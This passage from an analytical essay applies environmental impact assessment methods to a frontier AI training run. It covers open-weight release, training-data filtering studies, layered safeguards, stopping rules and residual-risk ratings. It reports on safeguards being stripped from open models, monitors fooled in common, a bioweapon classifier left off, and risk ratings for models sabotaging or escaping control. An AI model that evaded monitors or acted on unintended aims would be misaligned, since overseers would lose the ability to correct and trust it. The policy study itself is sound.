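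The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion replacing. Their own evidence suggests that businesses could often replace the models more easily. DoorDash said it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.

Criminals have no reason to stop. The committees describe public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also say anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

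The committees object mainly to Chinese influence, and they want the United States to build its own open-weight models. But their evidence about tracing copies would apply equally to an American model, because a criminal in another country could download it too and would be no easier to stop.

### Testing the worst version

A developer can at least test what an attacker might turn an open model into. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained copies to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

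The altered copies refused almost no requests and lost little general ability. In biology, they did about as well as OpenAI's o3 on average on outside tests and slightly worse on most internal ones. They were worse than o3 at hacking, and without hints both failed every simulated network break-in. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High danger level. On most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss.

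OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the unaltered model.

This is a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They did not alter the rival open models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps.

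A test like this also goes out of date, while the weights stay available. Attackers can now apply methods to gpt-oss that nobody had in August 2025. Developers can't be sure they removed the dangerous knowledge beforehand, either. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without that reduction.

### Releasing the example model

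The value of being able to withdraw a model depends partly on what other developers publish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, and that attackers with access to it would cause 5 units of harm a month. If the developer withdraws the hosted model after one month, the expected harm is

0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 units.

Published weights might remain useful to attackers for 20 months, which would bring the expected harm to 10 units. If a rival was going to publish an equally capable model after five months anyway, the open release would cause only the harm from the first five months, or 2.5 units.

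On the facts assumed so far, the best choice for the example run is probably to release the model to selected partners for a few weeks and then offer it as a hosted service. This serves the stated purpose, can pay for the chips, and lets the developer end access within hours. Releasing it to partners alone ranks second, and using it only for tests ranks third. Internal use would rank below testing if the model worked on its successor, because the public would bear the risk and get little in return. Releasing the weights openly ranks last as long as nobody knows what an attacker could do with the model.

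Test results and events outside the company could change that order.

| New fact | Effect on the order |
|---|---|
| The model can break into a well-defended network | Partners only, until they have fixed the most serious flaws |
| Outsiders repeatedly get past the safeguards | The hosted service falls below partners only |
| The model can't do much for research on its successor | Internal use rises above tests only |
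| A worst-case version stays below the danger levels and behind existing open models | Open weights rise, perhaps to first place |
| An equally dangerous open-weight model is already available | Keeping the weights private protects people less, so open weights rise |
| A capable thief could probably take the weights | All the narrower releases get worse |

The last row matters before training as well as after. If a thief copies the weights and passes them on, the public faces much the same danger as from an open release, and honest researchers and small companies get none of the benefits. A developer that can't prevent such a theft should improve its security before it starts the run.

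## Mitigation measures and the order in which they are preferred

Better locks on the data centre count as mitigation in an impact assessment because the developer adds them to a project it has already chosen. In the example run, the developer would still train the same model, with less risk that somebody steals it. A smaller run would be an alternative because it is a different project.

Assessors rank mitigation measures in a mitigation hierarchy. The Government of Canada's *Knowledge Perception and Application of the Mitigation Hierarchy* gives the usual order: avoid harm, minimise what is left, restore the site, and offset or compensate only as a last resort. For example, Fantasia would first try to avoid flooding Arcadia's fields, then try to flood fewer of them. Next it would drain and replant the flooded fields, and only then offer the farmers land elsewhere.

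Prevention comes first because restoring or offsetting damage usually costs more and fails more often, according to SPREP's *Using the Mitigation Hierarchy to manage impacts on biodiversity*, a guidance note for Pacific island countries. But developers often skip avoidance, the first step, according to *Avoiding impacts on biodiversity through strengthening the first stage*, by Phalan, Hayes and colleagues. Many don't think about it until the design is nearly fixed. Others promise to create habitat elsewhere instead, which critics call a "licence to trash". Phalan and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, deciding whether a project should go ahead before anyone discusses repairs.

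### Where mitigation ends and an alternative begins

The distinction between mitigation measures and alternatives is not always clear. Phalan and colleagues list four ways to avoid harm: cancelling a project (a dam in Brazil), moving it (a desalination plant in Namibia, away from a tern colony), timing it (no seismic surveys off Sakhalin while grey whales are there), and redesigning it (a pipeline tunnelled under an Irish estuary). Cancelling a project is the same as choosing the no-action alternative. The United Nations agreement on the high seas also allows preventive measures to include alternatives.

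The Espoo Convention requires an assessor to predict the impacts of each alternative but only to describe mitigation, so a developer that labelled a safer design "optional mitigation" could mention it in one sentence without comparing it with its own plan.

A measure can reasonably count as mitigation if the project still fits its description once the developer adds it. Suppose the developer leaves out the 1% of its training text that deals with making viruses more dangerous. This is mitigation, because the model would have the same size and compute and could still do office work, programming and most research. Leaving out all biology would make it a different project, because the stated purpose includes serving drug researchers and the model would be useless to them.

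Filtering still resembles an alternative in one way, because the developer has to choose it before pretraining. Adding it afterwards would mean repeating the pretraining, which would cost about $174 million. The assessor should therefore compare filtered and unfiltered versions of a small model, whether the report classes filtering as an alternative or as mitigation.

| Level | Fantasia's barrage | The example run |
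|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Build so that no fields flood | Leave hazardous text out of the data; give the model no practice at breaking into computers |
| Reduce | Keep the water lower | Safeguards on use, security for the weights, limits on working alone |
| Restore | Drain and replant the fields | Rebuild a hospital's computer systems after an attack |
| Compensate | Give the farmers other land | Pay the victims |

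### Leaving hazardous text out of the data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data keeps a model from learning the subject. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. A program first searched every document for words typical of papers on biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents had too few of these words to need further review, and the strictest filter discarded all the rest. A milder version passed suspicious documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones and reduced the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.

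Filtering costs little compared with training. The classifier used less than 1% of the training compute, and the whole filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 chips. The example run has 76 times as much text, so filtering it at the same speed would take about 220,000 chip-hours and cost $550,000, or a quarter of 1% of the budget for chips.

The effect was harder to measure because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers therefore removed the questions that models could guess, and also used a version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

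The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much in absolute terms. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text than paying for chips, since the research dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

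A filtered model can still use information it is given, and in the experiments the filtered models did well when shown a passage containing the answer. A model with web search could therefore recover some of what the filter removed, although a person could use the same search engine without the model. Filtering seems to work on knowledge but not on tendencies such as writing abusive text. The experiments covered only fairly small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

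Later studies agree that filtering works but differ on how much. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic's researchers filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, the model's accuracy above random guessing fell by a third on a test of harmful knowledge. A model that scored 45% where guessing scores 25% would drop to about 38%, still well above chance.

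Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. The example model is far larger than any in the experiment, but if the factor of 7,000 held for it, it would know about as much of the filtered subject as a model trained with 1.4×10^22 FLOP, which is less than O'Brien and colleagues used.

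The most recent result is more discouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the data hurt larger models more, as in the medical experiment, but retraining restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. By my 6ND arithmetic, that is under half a per cent of the computing used to train that model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone who already had suitable text could undo the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

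Filtering training data may not help much against hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking among the subjects for which nobody knows whether filtering can work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to suit broad fields of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. Mistakes are also slow to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive and error-prone, and that their results take a long time to arrive.

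*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also raises a political objection, pointing out that a filter that removes virology can also remove accounts of a massacre that a government would like people to forget. This would be easier to detect if developers published the list of subjects they filter, which they currently don't. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called developers "incredibly secretive" about their data in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

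For the example run, a strict filter on dangerous biology still looks worth $550,000. It would mainly protect against someone who steals the model, since the developer can also block dangerous requests on its own servers. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest putting the filtered material in a separate database open only to trusted users, so that researchers with a good reason could still use it.

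### Safeguards, security and limits on autonomy

For hacking, the developer has to rely mostly on reducing harm. It can train the model to refuse, check customers' identities, and run classifiers to detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company built with government experts. The classifier caught test requests from staff who didn't know it was running. But real conversations were often ambiguous in ways the synthetic training examples had not captured. A classifier for hacking would probably face far more ambiguous conversations, because security staff routinely ask about attacks.

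None of these safeguards is secure on its own. Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways around both refusals and classifiers. Neither would stop someone who had stolen the weights, so safeguards on use depend on protecting the weights from theft.

Several weak safeguards can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail on different attempts. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous attempts. If their failures are independent, one attempt in 100 gets through. If the skilled people who get past the first also get past the second, the figure is closer to ten in 100. O'Brien and colleagues saw both patterns when they combined filtering with circuit breaking, a later stage of training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. Circuit breaking stopped the model from using dangerous passages supplied to it, which filtering couldn't do. No combination withstood an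 attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with such passages.

Developers broadly accept the need for these measures. All twelve company safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 included safeguards on deployment, and eleven included security for the model weights. OpenAI's policy also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the policy's Critical level.

The developer can also limit the model's autonomy. Requiring a human check every hour instead of every day would give people more chances to notice a mistake, but a customer with a six-hour task would have to come back five times. The developer can change this limit in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a data filter.

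### Repair and compensation

Restoration in environmental law means repairing the affected environment, so it can still apply when model weights have spread and nobody can recall them. A company that spills oil cleans the beach, and a developer could similarly pay to rebuild a hospital's computer systems and recover its records from backups. This could work well for a hospital that lost a week of appointments, but it would do nothing for a patient who died that week, and restoration would do very little after an engineered epidemic.

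When a developer funds defences by paying volunteers to fix flaws before anyone attacks, the spending reduces harm and belongs one level above compensation. If the spending protects banks while the model's users attack hospitals, it is an offset and does not help the hospitals. In either case, the assessor should count only spending that would not have happened anyway.

Offsets for wetlands have the same weakness, and two of the remedies Phalan and colleagues mention would also apply here. A regulator could demand more than one unit of protection for each unit of expected harm, to allow for failures. It could also require a bond, which is money the developer deposits in advance. If rebuilding a hospital's systems cost $2 million and the assessment predicted up to 20 attacks, the bond would be $40 million. That money would pay for repairs. If the regulator could raise the bond when the forecast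 proved too low, the developer would also have a reason not to understate the number of attacks.

### What experts preferred in 2024

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. Each range below gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

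| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the company tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees and similar governance | 59–79% |
| Filtering of requests and answers | 51–84% |
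| Limits set by outsiders that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

Of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues singled out, only the filtering of requests and answers acts directly on what a user gets from the model. The others help people find out about a danger or make the company respond to it. Data curation and risk assessment before development were among the full list of 27 measures but not among the eight. Risk assessment before development is the closest thing on the list to an impact assessment of a training run. The experts may have doubted that anyone could predict a model's abilities before training it.

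The survey records opinion in 2024, before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. Only six people in the sample (7.9%) worked in industry. The questions also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. Much of the disagreement about AI regulation is over whether these assumptions would hold.

### A promise in a report and a condition in a permit

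An assessment can describe good mitigation measures that nobody carries out. The leading American case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service thought the development might reduce the valley's mule deer by 15%, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than half. Most of the damage would come from houses and roads around the resort, so most of the remedies, such as zoning to protect the deer's winter range, were up to the county.

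An appeals court held that the Forest Service needed a full mitigation plan before it could issue the permit, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An impact statement must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, though the agency doesn't have to adopt any of the measures or get an assurance that third parties will carry out theirs. Because the Act prohibits "uninformed" decisions but allows unwise ones, the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if that meant losing the entire deer herd.

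A developer could reason the same way about hospitals. It might predict in its assessment that the danger will be small if hospitals install security patches within a week, and under *Robertson* nobody would have to check whether they will. A careful regulator would ask for a second forecast that assumes hospitals don't install the patches in time.

Even the duty to discuss mitigation now has less support. The Court found this duty partly in the Act and "more expressly" in federal regulations. The government has since repealed those regulations, as the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirms. The Council has also withdrawn its guidance on carrying out and monitoring mitigation.

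Other systems write mitigation commitments into the permit. The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), as amended, requires project approvals to include any environmental conditions, measures to avoid, reduce and if possible offset significant harm, and monitoring where appropriate. Articles 34 to 37 of the United Nations agreement require a state to publish its conditions, monitor the effects and report on them periodically. The state must also review its approval if the developer breaks a condition or unforeseen harm appears. Other states can register concerns, and a scientific body can make recommendations. The authorising state must consider both but may reject them.

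The ski resort's permit contained binding conditions on things the company controlled, down to spark screens on the fireplaces. A permit for the example run could set similar conditions on the data filter, the security of the weights, the tests and the pauses.

### Monitoring and stopping rules for the example run

A stopping rule states in advance which result will halt or change the project. The permit could contain rules like these:

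| Stage | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A checkpoint scores above its forecast range | Training stops until the regulator accepts a new forecast |
| Reinforcement learning | The model takes over a well-defended test network | Training stops until stronger security is in place |
| Before release | The model knows the biology that the filter should have removed | No release until the developer has found out why |
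| After release | Ten or more attacks on hospitals with the model's help in three months | The limit on working alone falls from a day to an hour |
| Any time | Signs that someone has copied the weights | The developer warns the regulator and likely targets within a day |

The threshold of ten is based on the forecast of fewer than 20 attacks in the first year, or about five in three months. If attacks happened independently at that rate, ten or more would occur by chance in about 3% of quarters. If the true rate were twice as high, the count would reach ten in only 54% of quarters, so the rule could easily miss the problem at first. A threshold of eight would catch it in 78% of quarters, but would raise a false alarm in 13% of quarters if the forecast were right. Real attacks come in clusters, which would make false alarms more common.

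A hospital can seldom tell which model an attacker used, so to count the attacks that used a particular model, the regulator would have to match hospitals' reports against the developer's records of requests. This wouldn't work for attacks that used a stolen copy, because the developer would have no record of those requests.

Adaptive management means changing the measures as results come in. It suits the limit on working alone, which the developer can tighten and later relax, but it doesn't suit the data filter, and it can't bring back stolen weights. A regulator should therefore accept the argument that the developer can start now and fix problems later only for problems that somebody could fix.

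The developer is badly placed to enforce the rules on itself. Eight of the twelve policies in METR's comparison had conditions for halting development, but a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did two months after the comparison when it dropped its implied promise to pause. An outside evaluator can report a breach but can't stop the training run. A regulator could, if the law let it suspend the permit and fine the developer more than the $3 million a day that a pause would cost. The regulator would also need inspectors in the data centre, because the first three rules depend on test results that only the developer would otherwise see.

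## Residual risk and the decision whether it is acceptable

Some attacks will probably succeed even if the developer meets every condition in its permit. Initial risk is the risk a project would pose without mitigation, and residual risk is what remains after it. If Fantasia's barrage would flood 400 hectares of Arcadia as first designed, but only 50 once Fantasia agrees to keep the water lower, the residual harm is the loss of those 50 hectares.

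Residual risk is different from uncertainty. If engineers can only say that a dam will flood between 30 and 80 hectares, a better survey would narrow that range but would not reduce the flooding. Significance is the assessor's judgement of how much an effect matters, given its size, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Losing 50 hectares of rough grazing may be insignificant, but losing 50 hectares with a village on them would be significant. A significant effect can still be acceptable, and governments often approve dams with significant effects because they want the electricity.

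After an EIA, a public authority decides whether the risk is acceptable. The United Nations agreement on the high seas defines an EIA as a process "to inform decision-making". AI developers often both assess the risk and decide whether to accept it. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic describes the risks from its models, rates each one, and concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". A mining company might describe and rate its own risks, but a government would decide whether to accept them.

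### Three safeguards and a thousand attempts

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse the example model. The developer has trained the model to refuse, added a classifier that blocks dangerous answers, and hired staff to review suspicious accounts. As with the two safeguards in the previous chapter, each stops 90% of attempts. If all three fail independently,

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

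attempt gets through. If they all fail on the same attempts, 100 get through.

Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Nuclear engineers describe this with a number β, the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a common cause and affect all the safeguards at once. The number of attempts that get through is then roughly

1,000 × [0.1β + (0.1 × (1 − β))³].

| Share of failures in common (β) | Get past three safeguards | Get past four |
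|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the residual risk is already about eleven times the figure that assumes independent failures, and a fourth safeguard would hardly reduce it. The developer would reduce the risk much more by finding and removing the common cause. The independence assumption also affects the forecast of fewer than 20 successful attacks on hospitals. If all 1,000 attempts were aimed at hospitals and every one that got through succeeded, the forecast would hold only if β, the share of failures with a common cause, were below about a fifth.

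An assessment that reports a residual risk of 1 should therefore state that it assumes the safeguards fail independently, and give evidence for that assumption. Testers can try the classifier on attempts that have already got past the refusals, then measure how many of the remaining attempts the reviewers catch. In 1,000 realistic test attacks, about one would succeed if the failures were independent and about eleven if a tenth of them were shared, so a test of this size would usually show the difference. But the testers would have to be as good as real attackers, and they normally work with every safeguard switched on.

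The assessor also needs a list of the components the safeguards share, such as a login system or an off switch. In February, Anthropic used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, to monitor its staff's programming sessions and to check proposed changes to its code. Something that fooled the model in one check might well have fooled it in the other. The session monitor caught 91% of the simulated attacks in its largest test, but Anthropic acknowledged it had not tested its monitors from end to end.

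A more serious common-cause failure came to light later, in which blocking, logging and vetting all failed in the same place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. It also switched off the logging that would have let someone notice. About 50,000 people had access to the models without these safeguards during the eleven months to April 2026, and many of the vendors that hired them lacked adequate screening.

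Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, and staff read the 62 most worrying ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought. Its February report had listed the exemptions it knew about, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, but had left out the contractors.

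### Deciding how much is too much

Some industries use a number. American and European aviation rules require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. They worked this out from experience. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Allowing for 100 possible faults of this kind on each aircraft gives

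10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

A numerical risk limit chosen in advance gives the developer a clear target and makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But AI has no accident record comparable to aviation's. Engineers can't observe one aircraft for a billion flight hours, which would take 114,000 years, so they test its parts and calculate the risk of failure for the whole. They can't do this for a model whose attackers change their methods when one fails.

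Copying a number from another industry would also be risky. Since 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has aimed for a reactor to add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, or about one in two million a year. If a model imposed that risk on eight billion people, the expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year. A limit for AI would have to cover the total harm as well as the risk to each person.

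Aviation also has a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Developers could adopt this rule without estimating any probabilities. For a model, it would mean that no one setting, account or employee could disable more than one safeguard, a requirement that Anthropic's contractor platforms would not have met.

A company can test whether a model has reached an ability threshold, such as the High level at which OpenAI must add safeguards, before anyone gets hurt and without estimating how many attackers there are. But a developer can put all the required safeguards in place without estimating how many attacks will get past them. The developer can also move the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. According to The Next Web, it now covers models that can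 "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but it should come with an estimate of how much more risk the company is accepting.

A developer can also compare the risk with the benefits. Any useful technology would fail a test that allowed no risk, and a model that helps cure a disease justifies more risk than one that writes advertisements. The comparison is weakest when the people who benefit are different from those at risk, or when someone who benefits makes the comparison. In February, Anthropic's list of benefits included its safety research, its advice to governments, and discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofit organisations. The company did not total the benefits or the risks. Most of these benefits come from Anthropic being a leading company, so they would support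 releasing almost any model that kept it in the lead.

A safety case, which Belfield suggested developers might submit, divides the conclusion that a system is safe enough into separate claims and gives evidence for each. This suits a new technology because a reviewer can challenge a specific claim without needing a long record of accidents. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does something similar for misalignment, which here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. One of its eight numbered claims is that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims, based on different kinds of evidence, are only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason, which is the same problem as with the three safeguards.

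Safety cases can also become paperwork that justifies a decision somebody has already made, so they need a reader who is willing to reject them. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long.

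For the example run, a regulator could reasonably use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards the developer needs, and a safety case to judge whether they are enough. It could set a numerical limit for harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as attacks on hospitals. For an epidemic of a kind that has never happened, a numerical limit would mostly encourage the developer to produce a precise estimate with little data to support it.

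### The margin in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act. For each serious risk, a developer that signs it must normally define measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

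The developer must also leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after the tests, tests that understate what the model can do, and attackers who get around the safeguards. Suppose the developer of the example run decides that novices must not succeed at a dangerous task more than 30% of the time. If better tools could later add 5 percentage points, and the tests could be 4 points too low, the developer should act when the measured rate reaches 21%. The example model, at 22%, would already need stronger safeguards.

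An Anthropic trial shows why the margin of error matters when judging residual risk. Participants spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon, some with a model and some with only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which was 2.53 times as high and below the company's threshold of 2.8. But the margin of error was 13 points, and a score of 76% would have been about three times the control group's, above the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because it was not comfortable ruling out the need for them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points, so even the top of its range was well below the threshold.

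The Code's weakness is that the developer chooses both the tiers and the size of the margin. In aviation, the regulator sets the margin, normally requiring an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

### "Very low" and "low"

Published statements of residual risk are recent. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that later led to catastrophe. The February 2026 report covered four threats.

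| Threat | Conclusion in February | Main evidence | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model inside an organisation | "Very low but not negligible" | Tests of behaviour, limited abilities, monitoring | Anthropic rated the risk "low" in August |
| Automated research | "Very low" | A survey of 16 staff | METR accepted the conclusion but not the evidence |
| Known biological and chemical weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Classifiers, rewards for people who found ways past them | Anthropic changed its rating for February to "low" |
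| New biological and chemical weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Expert trials, tests of biological skill | Anthropic rewrote the threshold |

None of these ratings includes a probability. For a pandemic that would kill ten million people, a chance of one in 1,000 a year means 10,000 expected deaths a year, while one in a million means 10. A reader could fairly call either chance "very low". The wording also makes it hard to show later that the rating was wrong.

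The rating for automated research received the closest outside check. The threat is that a model might speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the results or the balance of power shifts. Opus 4.6 scored slightly too high on one test suite for Anthropic to rule out the danger that way, so the company relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

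METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with Anthropic's employee survey. The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. Five people first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to discuss it. In its original review, METR (2026) added that one of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic counted the person as a no. METR also objected that a model could greatly speed up research without replacing the researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

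METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. That is good evidence, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. An authority deciding in February would have been right to ask for more evidence.

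The August report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Keeping the estimate and widening the range around it would have been clearer, because readers can't tell from one word whether the danger grew or the company became less sure. Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model, but it was not slowing development in general.

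In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company can therefore assess a risk correctly and still apply its own rules late.

### Who gets to reject the argument

Outside evaluators now review some companies' risk assessments, but the companies still decide what to release. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR. They saw only the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent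 evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). METR has also written its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set limits on unacceptable risk and check them before each major investment. It quotes the US standards agency NIST, which says that work should stop when, among other things, "catastrophic risks are present". Read literally, this would stop any developer that called its catastrophic risk "not negligible", so somebody still has to decide how much catastrophic risk is enough to stop work.

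Amodei's proposal for outside tests and a government power to block models is part of a longer framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Large developers would also have to report the risk left after mitigation, and independent evaluators would review the report. This is much closer to the division of work in an EIA. But one of the framework's safeguards against government overreach would stop the responsible agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or the evaluator. If the developer and the evaluator both rated the risk as low and had followed the procedure, the agency could not decide that the risk was still too high.

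### People in other countries

Most of the people at risk from a frontier model can neither choose whether to take the risk, as airline passengers can, nor vote for the government that allows it, as people who live near a reactor usually can. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if the harm from an American model were spread evenly, 96% of those at risk would live elsewhere. Many of them may also benefit from the model, but nobody asked them whether they would accept the risk in exchange.

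Environmental treaties mostly give other countries a right to be heard. Under the BBNJ Agreement, the authorising state judges for itself whether it has made "all reasonable efforts", and this standard sets no limit on the harm that remains. Two states could both meet it even if one approved a model with 1 successful attack a year and the other approved a model with 100.

The standard is still useful because it can require improvements that a numerical limit would not. British nuclear regulators use both: they set a limit on the risk to the public, and below it the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it was worth. If one shared setting caused a tenth of the safeguard failures in the example run, a limit of 20 attacks would allow the developer to keep that setting, because the expected number is 11. A duty to make all reasonable efforts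 would require the developer to separate the controls, which might take an engineer a week and could cut the expected number to about 2.

Some treaties require consent. Under the Cartagena Protocol on living modified organisms, an exporter generally needs the importing country's agreement before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment. A country could similarly refuse to let a developer sell it access to a model, but a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack its hospitals. Consent would therefore have to cover the model's risks as well as its sale, and lawyers have not settled which countries count as affected. If every country did, any one government could veto every training run.

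States could instead agree on the limits before any developer applies or spends $225 million on the chips. Countries that will never train a frontier model would then have a say in how many attacks are acceptable.

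## Stating uncertainties and gaps in knowledge

Item (g) on the Espoo list and a similar item on the BBNJ list require an assessment to identify uncertainties and gaps in knowledge. Neither treaty requires an explanation of how the gaps affect the conclusions, so a developer could write "the effects of frontier models are uncertain" and arguably comply. To be useful, the developer's statement would also need to include how far each gap could change the forecast and whether anyone could close it before the decision.

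Scottish law is a little more specific. A schedule to its regulations, *Information for Inclusion in Environmental Impact Assessment Reports*, requires details of the difficulties in making the forecasts, such as technical deficiencies or lack of knowledge, and of the main uncertainties. According to a UNECE leaflet on the Espoo Convention, some of the information has to come from the affected country, which should supply what it reasonably can once it joins the procedure. The developer of the example run can't know how quickly hospitals abroad install security patches, and the governments there may not know either.

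### Four kinds of uncertainty

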